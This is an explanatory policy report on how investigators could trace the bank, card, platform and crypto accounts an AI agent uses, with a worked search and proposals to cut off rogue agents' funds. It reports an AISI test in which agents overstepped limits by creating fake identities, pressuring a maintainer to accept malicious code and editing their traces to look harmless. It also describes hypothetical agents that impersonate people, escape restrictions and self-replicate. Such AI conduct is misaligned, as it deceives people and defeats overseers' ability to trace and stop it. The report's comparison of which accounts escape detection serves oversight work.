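An AI agent can pay from a bank account, but the account has to be in someone else's name. Under US identification rules, a customer must be a "person". FinCEN's general definition of the word, quoted in its June 2026 proposal on stablecoin issuers, covers individuals, companies, trusts, Indian Tribes and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". Software is none of these, but if a legislature gave AI agents legal personality, the definition would probably cover them without any change to the rule.

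The proposal also treats an individual who opens an account for a group with no legal existence, such as a civic club, as the customer. Presumably the same rule would apply to a woman who opens an account so that her AI agent can pay suppliers, and the institution would record her details but nothing about the agent.

So a harmful agent's accounts would look like other people's accounts. They differ mainly in whose identity is on record:

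| Account | Identity on record | Who checked it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own | The operator | The bank | Application, statements, perhaps login records |
| A company's | The company and one to five people | The bank, relying on the company's word about its owners | The same, plus the ownership details |
| A third party's | The lender of the account, or a victim of theft | The bank, which checked the wrong person | The same, but under a misleading name |
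| A platform balance or card for agents | The platform's customer | The platform or its partner bank | The platform's logs and card records |
| A self-hosted wallet | Nobody | Nobody | Payments on a public blockchain |

The operator's own account is the easiest to trace. If an operator gives his agent the login to his current account, the bank already holds his verified name and taxpayer number, even if it does not know that software is making the payments. But investigators who know only the agent must first find out who runs it.

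A balance on a payment platform can be hard to find. A business might load $500 onto the platform and get a separate virtual card for each of its agents. The platform has a record of which customer has which card, but its bank may have only one large account, in the platform's name, holding the money of thousands of customers, so a search for the business at that bank could find nothing.

The platform may also have checked its customer less thoroughly than a bank would. FinCEN's proposal notes that money transmitters don't have banks' full duty to identify customers. They must have procedures for verifying customers and collect identifying details for transfers over $3,000 and cash transactions over $10,000. Such a firm might hold little identifying information about an agent with a small balance.

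An agent could create a self-hosted wallet without anyone's help or approval. Software generates a private key, which works like a password, and derives from it an address that can receive money. The blockchain publicly records every payment to and from the address, so investigators can see the wallet's history without a subpoena. The record doesn't include names, which investigators usually get from an exchange that identified its customer when money entered or left the wallet.

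### Card tokens for agents

Mastercard and Visa both launched schemes in 2025 that let agents pay openly by card. They rely on tokens, which are substitute card numbers. Phone payments already use them. The shop receives a number tied to the phone, and the card network matches it to the real card. Mastercard describes its Agentic Tokens as the same technology extended to agents. The company started with Citi and US Bank customers and planned to include all its US cardholders by mid-November 2025.

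Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to buy running shoes for under $120. Under the scheme that Visa describes to developers, the purchase goes roughly like this:

1. She adds her card to the agent company's service. Visa checks the card details and issues a token that only this agent can use for her.
2. She confirms her instruction with a passkey, a login secured by her own device.
3. The agent company registers the instruction with Visa.
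4. The agent gives the payment details to the shop, either through a direct software connection or by filling in the ordinary checkout form.

If the agent fills in the form, the shop may see what looks like an ordinary card sale, while Visa knows that the token belongs to an agent. The woman's bank identified her when she became a customer, so the token links a known cardholder to a particular agent service. That link would not exist if she had pasted her card number into a chat.

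Companies that provide agents need approval to use the scheme, and Visa requires them to complete several certification programmes. In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, through which approved agents send identifying information to shops. Visa says this helps shops tell approved agents from malicious bots. Mastercard has a comparable tool called Agent Sign-Up, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Pushes Agentic Pay Global Ahead of Holiday Season*.

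VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* objects that this makes Visa a gatekeeper, because it decides which agents shops can easily trust, and notes that Visa had not published detailed guidance on who bears the loss when an agent buys something its user didn't authorise. Both complaints are fair from a shop's point of view. A gatekeeper is convenient for investigators, because one company would hold a list of approved agent providers and the tokens issued to them, although nobody has to join the list to use a card.

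### Google's signed permissions

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed permissions, called mandates, to payments made by card or other means, but doesn't move money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires the screen where the user gives consent to run on predictable code, with no AI model.

Mandates come in two kinds. A Checkout Mandate proves to the shop that the agent may place a particular order, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Both contain a hash of the order, a short code computed from its text. If anyone changes the price or the items, the hash no longer matches the order.

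When a person is present, they see the final order and approve it. The autonomous mode is more interesting here, because the agent completes the purchase alone. In the shoe example:

1. The woman approves an "open" mandate that sets limits, such as running shoes for under $120. It contains the agent's public key, which others can use to check the agent's signature.
2. The agent finds a pair for $110 and signs a "closed" mandate for that exact order.
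3. The agent sends both mandates to the companies that have to check them.
4. They confirm that the agent's signature matches the key in the open mandate, and that the order is within the limits.

The agent may not use the same open mandate for a second order unless the first was rejected. AP2 also recommends making the permission expire as soon as the task allows.

A payment in this mode carries the signature of an agent's key, which is strong evidence that software completed it. But the key can link two purchases only if the agent used it for both, and it identifies the operator only if someone recorded whose agent held it. A company that provides agents may authorise mandates on its users' behalf, in which case investigators would have to ask that company who the user was.

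The evidence may also be scattered across companies because, to protect privacy, the agent must show each company only the parts of the open mandate that company needs. The shop might hold the description of the shoes, and the payment company might hold the price limit.

### OpenAI's protocol and payments from software

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI published with the payment company Stripe in September 2025, also relies on limited tokens. When a customer picks something in ChatGPT, OpenAI passes the payment details to the shop's payment processor. The processor returns a token that the shop can charge up to a maximum amount and before an expiry date. As with the card networks' schemes, the card normally belongs to someone a bank has identified.

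Stablecoin payments don't always need one. The best-known method, x402, came from the crypto exchange Coinbase in 2025 and is named after the web's error code for "payment required". A program requests data from a website, and the site replies with a price and a wallet address. The program signs a stablecoin payment and repeats its request with the payment attached. The site sends the data once it, or a company working for it, has checked the payment.

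The buyer doesn't need an account with the site, which suits software that makes thousands of purchases worth a few cents each. An exchange that hosts the buyer's wallet should know who its customer is, but possibly nobody knows who owns a self-hosted wallet. The blockchain entry looks the same whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent signed the payment.

The two approaches can work together. AP2 includes a developer sample that uses its mandates with x402 when a human is present. If someone stores the shopper's signed approval, there is a record of it alongside the anonymous transfer.

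### Whether a bank would keep the mark

AP2's designers intended the bank to know when an AI agent is involved in a payment. An April 2026 description of the protocol says the Payment Mandate should "signal AI agent involvement and user presence" to the payment network and the card issuer. Mastercard, more vaguely, promises banks "enhanced visibility" and says agents' payments will be "securely authorized and identified". PayPal says only that it "could" put data from mandates into the standard messages that carry card payments.

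AP2 lists the companies that might be able to produce a mandate in a dispute, including the shop, the card network and the payment processor. But it doesn't specify how long they should keep mandates or how anyone would retrieve them. It suggests that an automatic way to request a Checkout Mandate by its transaction number would be very useful, but leaves this for a later version.

A company that stores mandates only to settle disputes might delete them after a few months. Banks keep customers' identifying details for much longer, so an investigator looking in the third year could find the cardholder's name but no sign that an agent had made the payments. Even a bank that keeps the mark identifying a payment as an agent's may not pass it on. An analyst writing a SAR would have to notice the agent and would probably have to mention it in the narrative.

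A more serious weakness is that a payment is marked only when the agent pays through one of these schemes. An agent with a card number or bank login can pay just as the account holder would. So a missing mark is poor evidence that a human made the payment, and most marked payments will come from operators with nothing to hide.

### Agent identifiers and "know your agent"

"Know your agent" proposals, named after banks' "know your customer" identity checks, say that a shop or bank should check which agent it is dealing with, who runs it and what it is allowed to do. Visa's approval process and Mastercard's sign-up tool are early private versions. According to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce*, both companies want shops and card issuers to be able to check that a payment comes from an approved participant.

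A common standard may follow. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working with Mastercard on a credential that proves a shopper approved an agent's payment. Two FIDO working groups are also continuing to standardise Google's AP2, according to a June 2026 copy of the protocol's website.

The hard part is deciding whether the identifier should refer to the model, one running copy of it or its operator. Thousands of operators may run copies of the same model, so the model's name would do little to narrow an investigator's search. An identifier for one running copy would be much more precise, but the copy might exist for only ten minutes. The operator lasts longest and can own property, go to court and be named in a 314(a) request. PayPal also holds the user, the shop or the card issuer responsible, rather than the agent.

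An identifier for an AI agent would help trace accounts only if it led reliably to a verified operator. Its usefulness would depend on how well the operator's identity was checked, and a stolen identity would defeat it, just as it defeats an account register.

Permanent identifiers would also reduce ordinary users' privacy, because shops and payment companies could use them to connect everything a person buys through an agent. This conflicts with AP2's rule of showing each company as little as possible. One compromise would be to use a different identifier for each shop and let a single registrar connect them under a court order. That would restore much of the privacy, but the registrar's records would be another valuable target for thieves, as FICOBA was in France.

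### Can agents get accounts unaided?

In July 2026, AI agents invented people during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of an exercise in which agents using seven models were supposed to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

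In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, or about one in five. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, so this rate is a rough guide at best.

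In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

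The agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If agents shared a payment account this way, its history would mix the activity of several agents, and an investigator could easily attribute all of it to one of them.

AISI's post mentions no bank account, payment card or crypto wallet, so this is not a known case of an agent obtaining a financial account, though agents may have obtained one elsewhere. The incident does show that some agents will invent identities without being told to, at least in a test with few restrictions. AISI says it can't yet be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the task, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

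Signing up to a software site as an invented person is much easier than opening a bank account, because such sites often ask for little more than an email address. The institute had tested the harder skill in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of tasks based on what an AI system would need to do to copy itself and keep running, including obtaining money and computing power. The models it tested could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks. Those models are well over a year old, and agents have since improved so much that the result is weak evidence about current ones.

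An agent may not need to pass the check, because a person can open the account and hand over the login. That person could be the operator, someone paid to do it or someone the agent has deceived. A harmful agent therefore seems most likely to have a mix of accounts that people opened and wallets that it created itself.

### Who identifies the holder of a stablecoin

The GENIUS Act of 2025 makes licensed stablecoin issuers financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act and requires them to identify their account holders. FinCEN and the banking regulators had to decide who counts as an account holder. Under their June 2026 proposal, issuers would have to identify only the customers they deal with directly.

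Suppose an exchange buys $10 million of new coins from an issuer and sells $500 of them to a man in Denver. He moves the $500 to a wallet that his AI agent controls, and the agent pays a data supplier. The issuer would generally have to identify the exchange, unless a federal financial regulator already supervises it. The issuer wouldn't have to identify the man, the wallet's holder or the supplier, even though every transfer goes through the issuer's smart contract, the blockchain program that records which address owns which coins.

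The agencies justify the exemption by saying that a smart contract doesn't collect the information needed to verify anyone, and that issuers would find it "nearly impossible" to identify every user worldwide. They also feared that requiring issuers to do so could cripple the industry. They are probably right about the difficulty, but the exemption covers exactly the transfers that an agent with its own wallet would take part in.

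The holder might still face a check when turning the coins into dollars. Someone who got coins elsewhere could become the issuer's customer by asking it to redeem them, and the agencies asked for comments on whether to clarify this. The holder can instead sell the coins through an exchange, which has its own duties, or to another person, who may have none.

Issuers would collect slightly better details than banks keep on file. They would have to record an individual's date of birth and also a company's date of formation, which could help distinguish companies with similar names. They also couldn't accept a post office box or a virtual office as the customer's physical address.

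The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the rule would apply to about 50 issuers at first. The firm expects a final version in 2027, taking effect 12 months later, so issuers may not have to comply until 2028. In April, FinCEN and OFAC proposed a companion rule, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), which would also require issuers to file reports, keep records and comply with sanctions.

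Freezing a stablecoin can be easier than finding its owner. Most issuers' smart contracts can block transfers, and the GENIUS Act requires licensed issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders. With a wallet's address and a suitable order, the authorities might have the coins frozen without knowing who owns them, as in the recall of a stolen bank payment. In June 2025 the US government filed a court claim to more than $225.3 million in stablecoins that it linked to investment fraud. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it.

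### The crypto rules that FinCEN withdrew

FinCEN dropped three proposals that would have created more records of crypto payments, two on October 5, 2026, and the third on November 6.

**Self-hosted wallets.** A December 2020 proposal covered payments between a customer of a bank or money services business and someone with a self-hosted wallet. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules*, the institution would have had to keep records of payments over $3,000, report those over $10,000, and obtain details about the wallet holder, with whom it had no relationship.

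This was the proposal most relevant to an agent with its own wallet. If the man in Denver had sent $4,000 from an exchange to such a wallet, the exchange would have had to record who the recipient was. That information would probably have come from him, and he could have lied or truthfully said that the wallet was his. But a report on a payment over $10,000 would at least have put the wallet's address into FinCEN's database with the name of an identified customer. Without the rule, that happens only if the exchange finds the payment suspicious.

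Mixers combine or delay many people's payments so that outsiders can't match senders with recipients. A 2023 US Treasury proposal, since withdrawn, would have made institutions report payments that involved mixing abroad, including wallet and internet addresses. The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026) quotes FinCEN's concern about "a chilling effect on legitimate activity", although the bureau still believes that criminals use mixers to hinder investigations.

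The rule defined mixing very broadly and included the use of single-use wallets. Payment software might well create a new wallet for every job for ordinary reasons, so the rule could have produced a great many reports about harmless programs. Its loss therefore matters less than the loss of the wallet proposal.

**Smaller cross-border transfers.** Financial institutions must collect and pass on information about the parties to any transfer of $3,000 or more. *Threshold for the Requirement To Collect, Retain, and Transmit Information* (2020), issued jointly by FinCEN and the Federal Reserve, would have lowered that threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States. It was also meant to clarify how the duty applies to crypto-assets.

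When FinCEN made the proposal, it argued that criminals were increasingly using smaller payments. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for crypto users, replied that the change would put more ordinary payments under "warrantless financial surveillance". According to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026), FinCEN said it withdrew the proposal because more than five years had passed, the crypto industry had changed, and more public comment would help. FinCEN left open the possibility of a new proposal.

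The lower threshold of $250 would have mattered for an agent that pays a foreign supplier $1,000 a week through an exchange. Each payment would have carried identifying information to the foreign institution, and investigators could have requested it from either institution. The exchange still knows its own customer, but without the lower threshold the foreign institution may receive much less information. The withdrawal makes no difference for purchases of a few cents, which fall below both thresholds.

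## A worked search for one AI agent's accounts

### Whom a request could name

A search for an AI agent's accounts must start with a person or company, because a 314(a) request can't name software as a subject. Investigators would list the people and companies whose accounts the agent used, with any aliases, and certify that they reasonably suspect each person or company of terrorist activity or money laundering. FinCEN must make the same certification when it searches on its own behalf, according to the eCFR's text of the rule.

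Suppose a man in Oregon has an AI agent advertise flats that don't exist and move the deposits through several accounts. He knows the money came from fraud, so an agency could name him for laundering. It could also name a friend who knowingly lent him an account. The rule would still apply if the money moved abroad, because it covers foreign conduct that would count as laundering in the United States.

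The test is harder to meet when nobody intended the harm. Suppose a firm's AI purchasing agent, without instructions, steals $200,000 from a supplier and spreads it among the firm's accounts. The federal laundering statutes generally require someone to know that the money came from a crime. The managers didn't know, and prosecutors can't charge software, so there may be no launderer. The rule therefore works better against a criminal who uses an agent than against an agent that causes harm on its own. An agency might still get its search early in the case, because investigators who see stolen money in the firm's accounts can reasonably suspect the managers before learning what the agent did.

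Some serious harms may involve no laundering. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and its operator pays for the servers with his salary, the break-in is a crime but has produced no money to launder. Sending clean money across the US border to promote certain crimes can also count as laundering, but that exception won't cover every case. The legal definition of terrorism is also narrow. It covers acts dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government, so cutting off a city's water while pursuing an unrelated goal might not qualify.

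When the harm doesn't qualify under the 314(a) rule, investigators can still search FinCEN's database of reports. The rule also doesn't limit their other powers to get information directly from a bank, but they first have to work out which bank to ask.

Stolen identities create a different problem. If the agent opened an account in the name of a nurse whose details it had stolen, she is a victim, and an agency can't honestly certify that it suspects her. The agency might instead list her name as an alias of the operator, but banks would then search for her, report her genuine accounts as well as the false one, and perhaps treat her as a suspected launderer.

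Carole House, who has worked at FinCEN and the White House, told a congressional subcommittee that code acting as a party to a transaction challenges core assumptions of the Bank Secrecy Act (*Testimony of Carole House*, 2026). She said it was unsettled whether the people who direct an agent or the companies that supply its technology would be responsible.

One answer, discussed in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is to give the agent a limited legal personality. A court could then fine the agent, require it to carry insurance or freeze its funds. The paper gives the practical reason that a court order needs a stable target that can hold assets, but warns that full personhood could let people shift blame onto software. An agency could presumably name such an agent in a 314(a) request, but the search would match only accounts opened under its registered name.

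### Twenty accounts and two rounds of searching

The man in Oregon is the easier legal case, so suppose an agency investigates him. All the numbers in this example are invented. His agent uses 20 accounts:

- five in his own name at US banks;
- four in the names of two companies he controls, also at US banks;
- four third-party accounts at US banks, two borrowed and two opened with stolen identities;
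- four abroad, each in a different country;
- three self-hosted wallets.

The agency first names only him. If all his banks are on FinCEN's list and search correctly, they report matches within 28 days of FinCEN's approval. These matches lead to his five accounts, or 25% of the total. The agency then subpoenas the records, which take another 30 days. The records show payments to the two companies and transfers to two foreign countries.

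A second request names the companies and finds their four accounts, bringing the total to nine (45%). Meanwhile, FinCEN writes to the FIUs in the two countries, and each finds one account, for a total of 11 (55%). FinCEN has no grounds to ask the other two countries because it has no sign of a link to them.

Information sharing between banks under section 314(b) reveals the last two accounts. One of the man's banks sends others the device details from his logins, and two banks find the same device on third-party accounts. One of these accounts has never sent any money, because its bank blocked the only payment the agent attempted. The banks can still discuss it, since FinCEN allows them to share information about attempted transactions. The banks file SARs, and the agency now knows of 13 accounts (65%).

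| Latest day | What has happened | Accounts known | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Banks answer the request about the man | 5 | 25% |
| 58 | His bank records arrive | 5 | 25% |
| 86 | Banks answer the request about his companies | 9 | 45% |
| 88 | Two foreign FIUs reply | 11 | 55% |
| 88 | The agency finds the banks' SARs | 13 | 65% |

The first row is slightly generous, because the agency can't count the accounts until the records arrive.

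The two rounds of searching take up to 56 days, or eight weeks, without the wait for records. If the agent gains one account a week and the searches find none of the new ones, then even with instant records and replies:

completeness = 13 ÷ (20 + 8) = 46%

With the delays in the table, the search takes more than 12 weeks:

completeness = 13 ÷ (20 + 12) = 41%

If the authorities then freeze all 13 accounts, the agent still has 19, only one fewer than it started with.

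The agency could begin a third round, using records from the accounts it has just found. This would take about eight weeks (30 days for the records and 28 for the search), during which the agent would gain eight more accounts, for a total of 40. If the agency found three more accounts, it would know of 16, or 40%, a slightly smaller share than before. It would have to find at least four to increase that share.

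The assumption that every new account escapes is pessimistic. A later request would find any in the man's or his companies' names, and FinCEN can ask banks to keep reporting new accounts in a particular case. New accounts in borrowed names would still be hard to find.

### The same search with a central register

If the United States had a central account register that recorded beneficial owners, as Germany's system does, one query on the man's name would return his five accounts and his companies' four, perhaps overnight. The agency would know of nine accounts, or 45%, on day 1 instead of day 86.

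It would still need bank records to find the foreign links. If those took 30 days, and the foreign FIUs then replied within the five working days that EU law will require of them, the agency could finish on about day 38. This assumes that the banks have also compared their device records by then. The agent would have gained five accounts in that time:

completeness = 13 ÷ (20 + 5) = 52%

Freezing the 13 would leave the agent with 12 accounts, compared with 19 in the slower search. The agency could also repeat the query every night, so it would see a new account in the man's name within a day or so. The rise from 41% to 52% would therefore understate the improvement.

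Searching the register turns up no additional third-party accounts, because they are listed under the names of friends and victims whom the agency has no reason to look up yet. The agency would also not search the two foreign countries with no visible link to the man.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the original search. Except in the last row, the agent gains no new accounts.

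| Change | Accounts known | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| A crypto exchange's records reveal all three wallets | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Foreign FIUs find nothing | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Sharing between banks finds nothing | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| The man's bank records don't reveal his companies | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Eight of the nine accounts in his and his companies' names are in borrowed names instead | 5 of 20 | 25% |
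| Nobody knows who operates the agent | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| The agent gains an account every day for eight weeks | 13 of 76 | 17% |

Knowing the operator makes the biggest difference. Without a name, the agency has no one to ask about in its first request, so it never reaches the records that reveal the companies and foreign transfers. That leaves only the two third-party accounts that the banks might notice on their own. Even these may be harder to find, because in the original search the banks started from the operator's device.

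Gaining one account a week may be a reasonable rate for bank accounts, which require identity checks, but it is far too low for wallets, since software can create thousands in an hour. If the agent had made 1,000 more wallets and left them all empty, the 13 known accounts would be only about 1% of its 1,020 accounts. For wallets, the share of the agent's money that investigators have found is therefore a better measure than the share of its accounts.

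Foreign FIUs and sharing between banks matter less in the table because each contributes only two accounts. With a different mix of accounts, either could matter most. If 15 of the 20 accounts were abroad, the result would depend mainly on how many countries FinCEN had grounds to ask.

### An easy case and a hard one

The search would be most likely to succeed if one firm ran the agent openly. Suppose a manufacturer in Chicago uses a purchasing agent with two bank accounts, a balance on a payment platform and a wallet at a crypto exchange. The agent starts placing fraudulent orders. The firm's accountant can list all four accounts that morning, and the firm can give investigators the statements without a subpoena. The investigators don't need a 314(a) request, and their agency might not qualify for one.

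The firm can also stop the spending before the search is finished. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but blocking credentials that the firm manages presumably wouldn't affect an account the agent had opened elsewhere.

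The accountant can list only the accounts the firm knows about. Agents invented identities in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, so investigators should also check the firm's statements for unfamiliar payees. If the agent had secretly opened one account, the firm's list would cover four of the five. A payment from one of those four would probably reveal the fifth, unless the agent had funded it from outside the firm.

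The search is harder when no operator helps. *ACAMS Today*, a trade magazine for compliance staff, describes a hypothetical agent asked to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to sell the shoes as a test, so it impersonates a human, sets up or buys a company, and opens bank accounts or wallets remotely. The magazine presents this as a possibility for the near future. A bank's file on such an agent might contain only false or stolen names.

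*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes "unstoppable autonomous agents" that nobody can switch off and that might have access to crypto wallets. Someone could deploy one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself. As Qu and colleagues point out, the more such an agent changes and copies itself, the harder it becomes to trace its acts to a particular person. Investigators would then lack the name this example depends on.

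Suppose an agent of this kind uses 40 accounts: two in its original operator's name, 22 in borrowed or stolen names, 12 in six foreign countries, and four wallets. If investigators find the operator's two, five of the borrowed or stolen ones, and three of the foreign ones, they know of 10, or 25%. The 22 accounts in borrowed or stolen names might belong to 22 people who have never met, so investigators would have to connect each one to the agent separately.

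Most real cases would probably fall between these two. An operator may be easy to identify but refuse to talk, or may cooperate fully but know very little about what the agent did.

### Proposals to cut off a rogue AI's money

Governments might not need to find every account if they could stop an agent from making payments. Denton (2025) argues this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, published on a blog where Bank of England staff share their own views. Most payments pass through a few networks and firms, such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe, which can observe and refuse transactions. If agents depend on these firms, withdrawing their access could work as a "de facto 'kill switch'".

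Denton suggests several measures that governments could prepare in advance:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control;
- limits on what agents may buy and how much they may spend;
- warnings when an agent makes an unusual payment;
- powers to deny agents service in high-risk situations.

These controls are attractive partly because governments could relax them if fears about agents proved exaggerated. Denton also argues that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes harmful behaviour difficult enough. This standard is lower and more realistic than finding every account.

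But a payment network can block an agent only if it can tell which payments are the agent's. Registration would help with the Chicago firm, which has no reason to hide its agent. In the Oregon example, the third-party accounts would look like those of ordinary people, so a network would need the same information the search failed to find. Denton's controls would probably work well on registered agents that malfunction, but less well on agents run by criminals.

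Crypto is the main point of disagreement. Denton accepts that agents could use it to avoid the usual networks, but argues that most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money, so governments can watch the exchanges that convert crypto into it. Qu and colleagues reply that persistent agents can exist despite central control, which affects only how common they are. An agent could run on computers in several countries and pay from its own wallets.

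Both positions seem right, but they apply to different threats. Making agents rarer and poorer would prevent a great deal of harm if thousands of them were committing fraud, but a control that stops 95% of agents may not stop a single very dangerous one. Qu and colleagues therefore favour measures that don't depend on identifying the agent, such as watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and adding checks that distinguish humans from software.

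Even a cooperative operator may be unable to recover crypto that an agent has already committed. According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025), nobody can alter a smart contract once it is running, including the person who wrote it. If an agent has put money in a contract that pays a supplier automatically, switching off the agent may not stop the payments. A stablecoin issuer might still be able to freeze the coins.

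Emergency plans for AI systems that escape human control pay less attention to money. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists things such a system would depend on, including data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Its plan is to contain the system by restricting these, and it mentions only in passing that the system might control money. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports an exercise about a cyberattack that might have come from a rogue AI agent. Participants prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security for chips that would stop working without valid authorisation, which would cut off computing power rather than funds.

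Leaving money out makes sense for the fastest emergencies, since nobody could wait 12 weeks for bank records while an AI system spread. But payment records could help with the things these plans try to control. If the Oregon man's statements show $3,000 a month going to a cloud company, investigators know where to look for the agent's servers. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a newly independent system still relies on computers that the authorities can identify. An emergency 314(a) search has sometimes produced answers in two days, so it might be useful in that period if investigators already had a name and a legal basis for the request.

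RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger, which is another reason to start early. It also notes that no clear thresholds exist for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so an agency could lose days deciding whether the case was urgent.

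House's recommendations would improve the existing channels without creating a new one. They include:

- changing section 314(b) so that it explicitly protects sharing about fraud, cybercrime and sanctions violations;
- extending legal protection for sharing beyond financial institutions, to financial service providers and other entities;
- adopting a standard format that lets computers exchange warning signs in real time, as cybersecurity teams already do;
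- automating FinCEN's Rapid Response Program and extending it to crypto and financial technology firms.

The first change would help banks share information about the hospital break-in, where they might suspect a cybercrime but no laundering. It would not widen 314(a), so investigators still couldn't ask every bank to search for the operator. The last change could do more against an agent that gains accounts quickly, because a recall doesn't require knowing who runs the agent.
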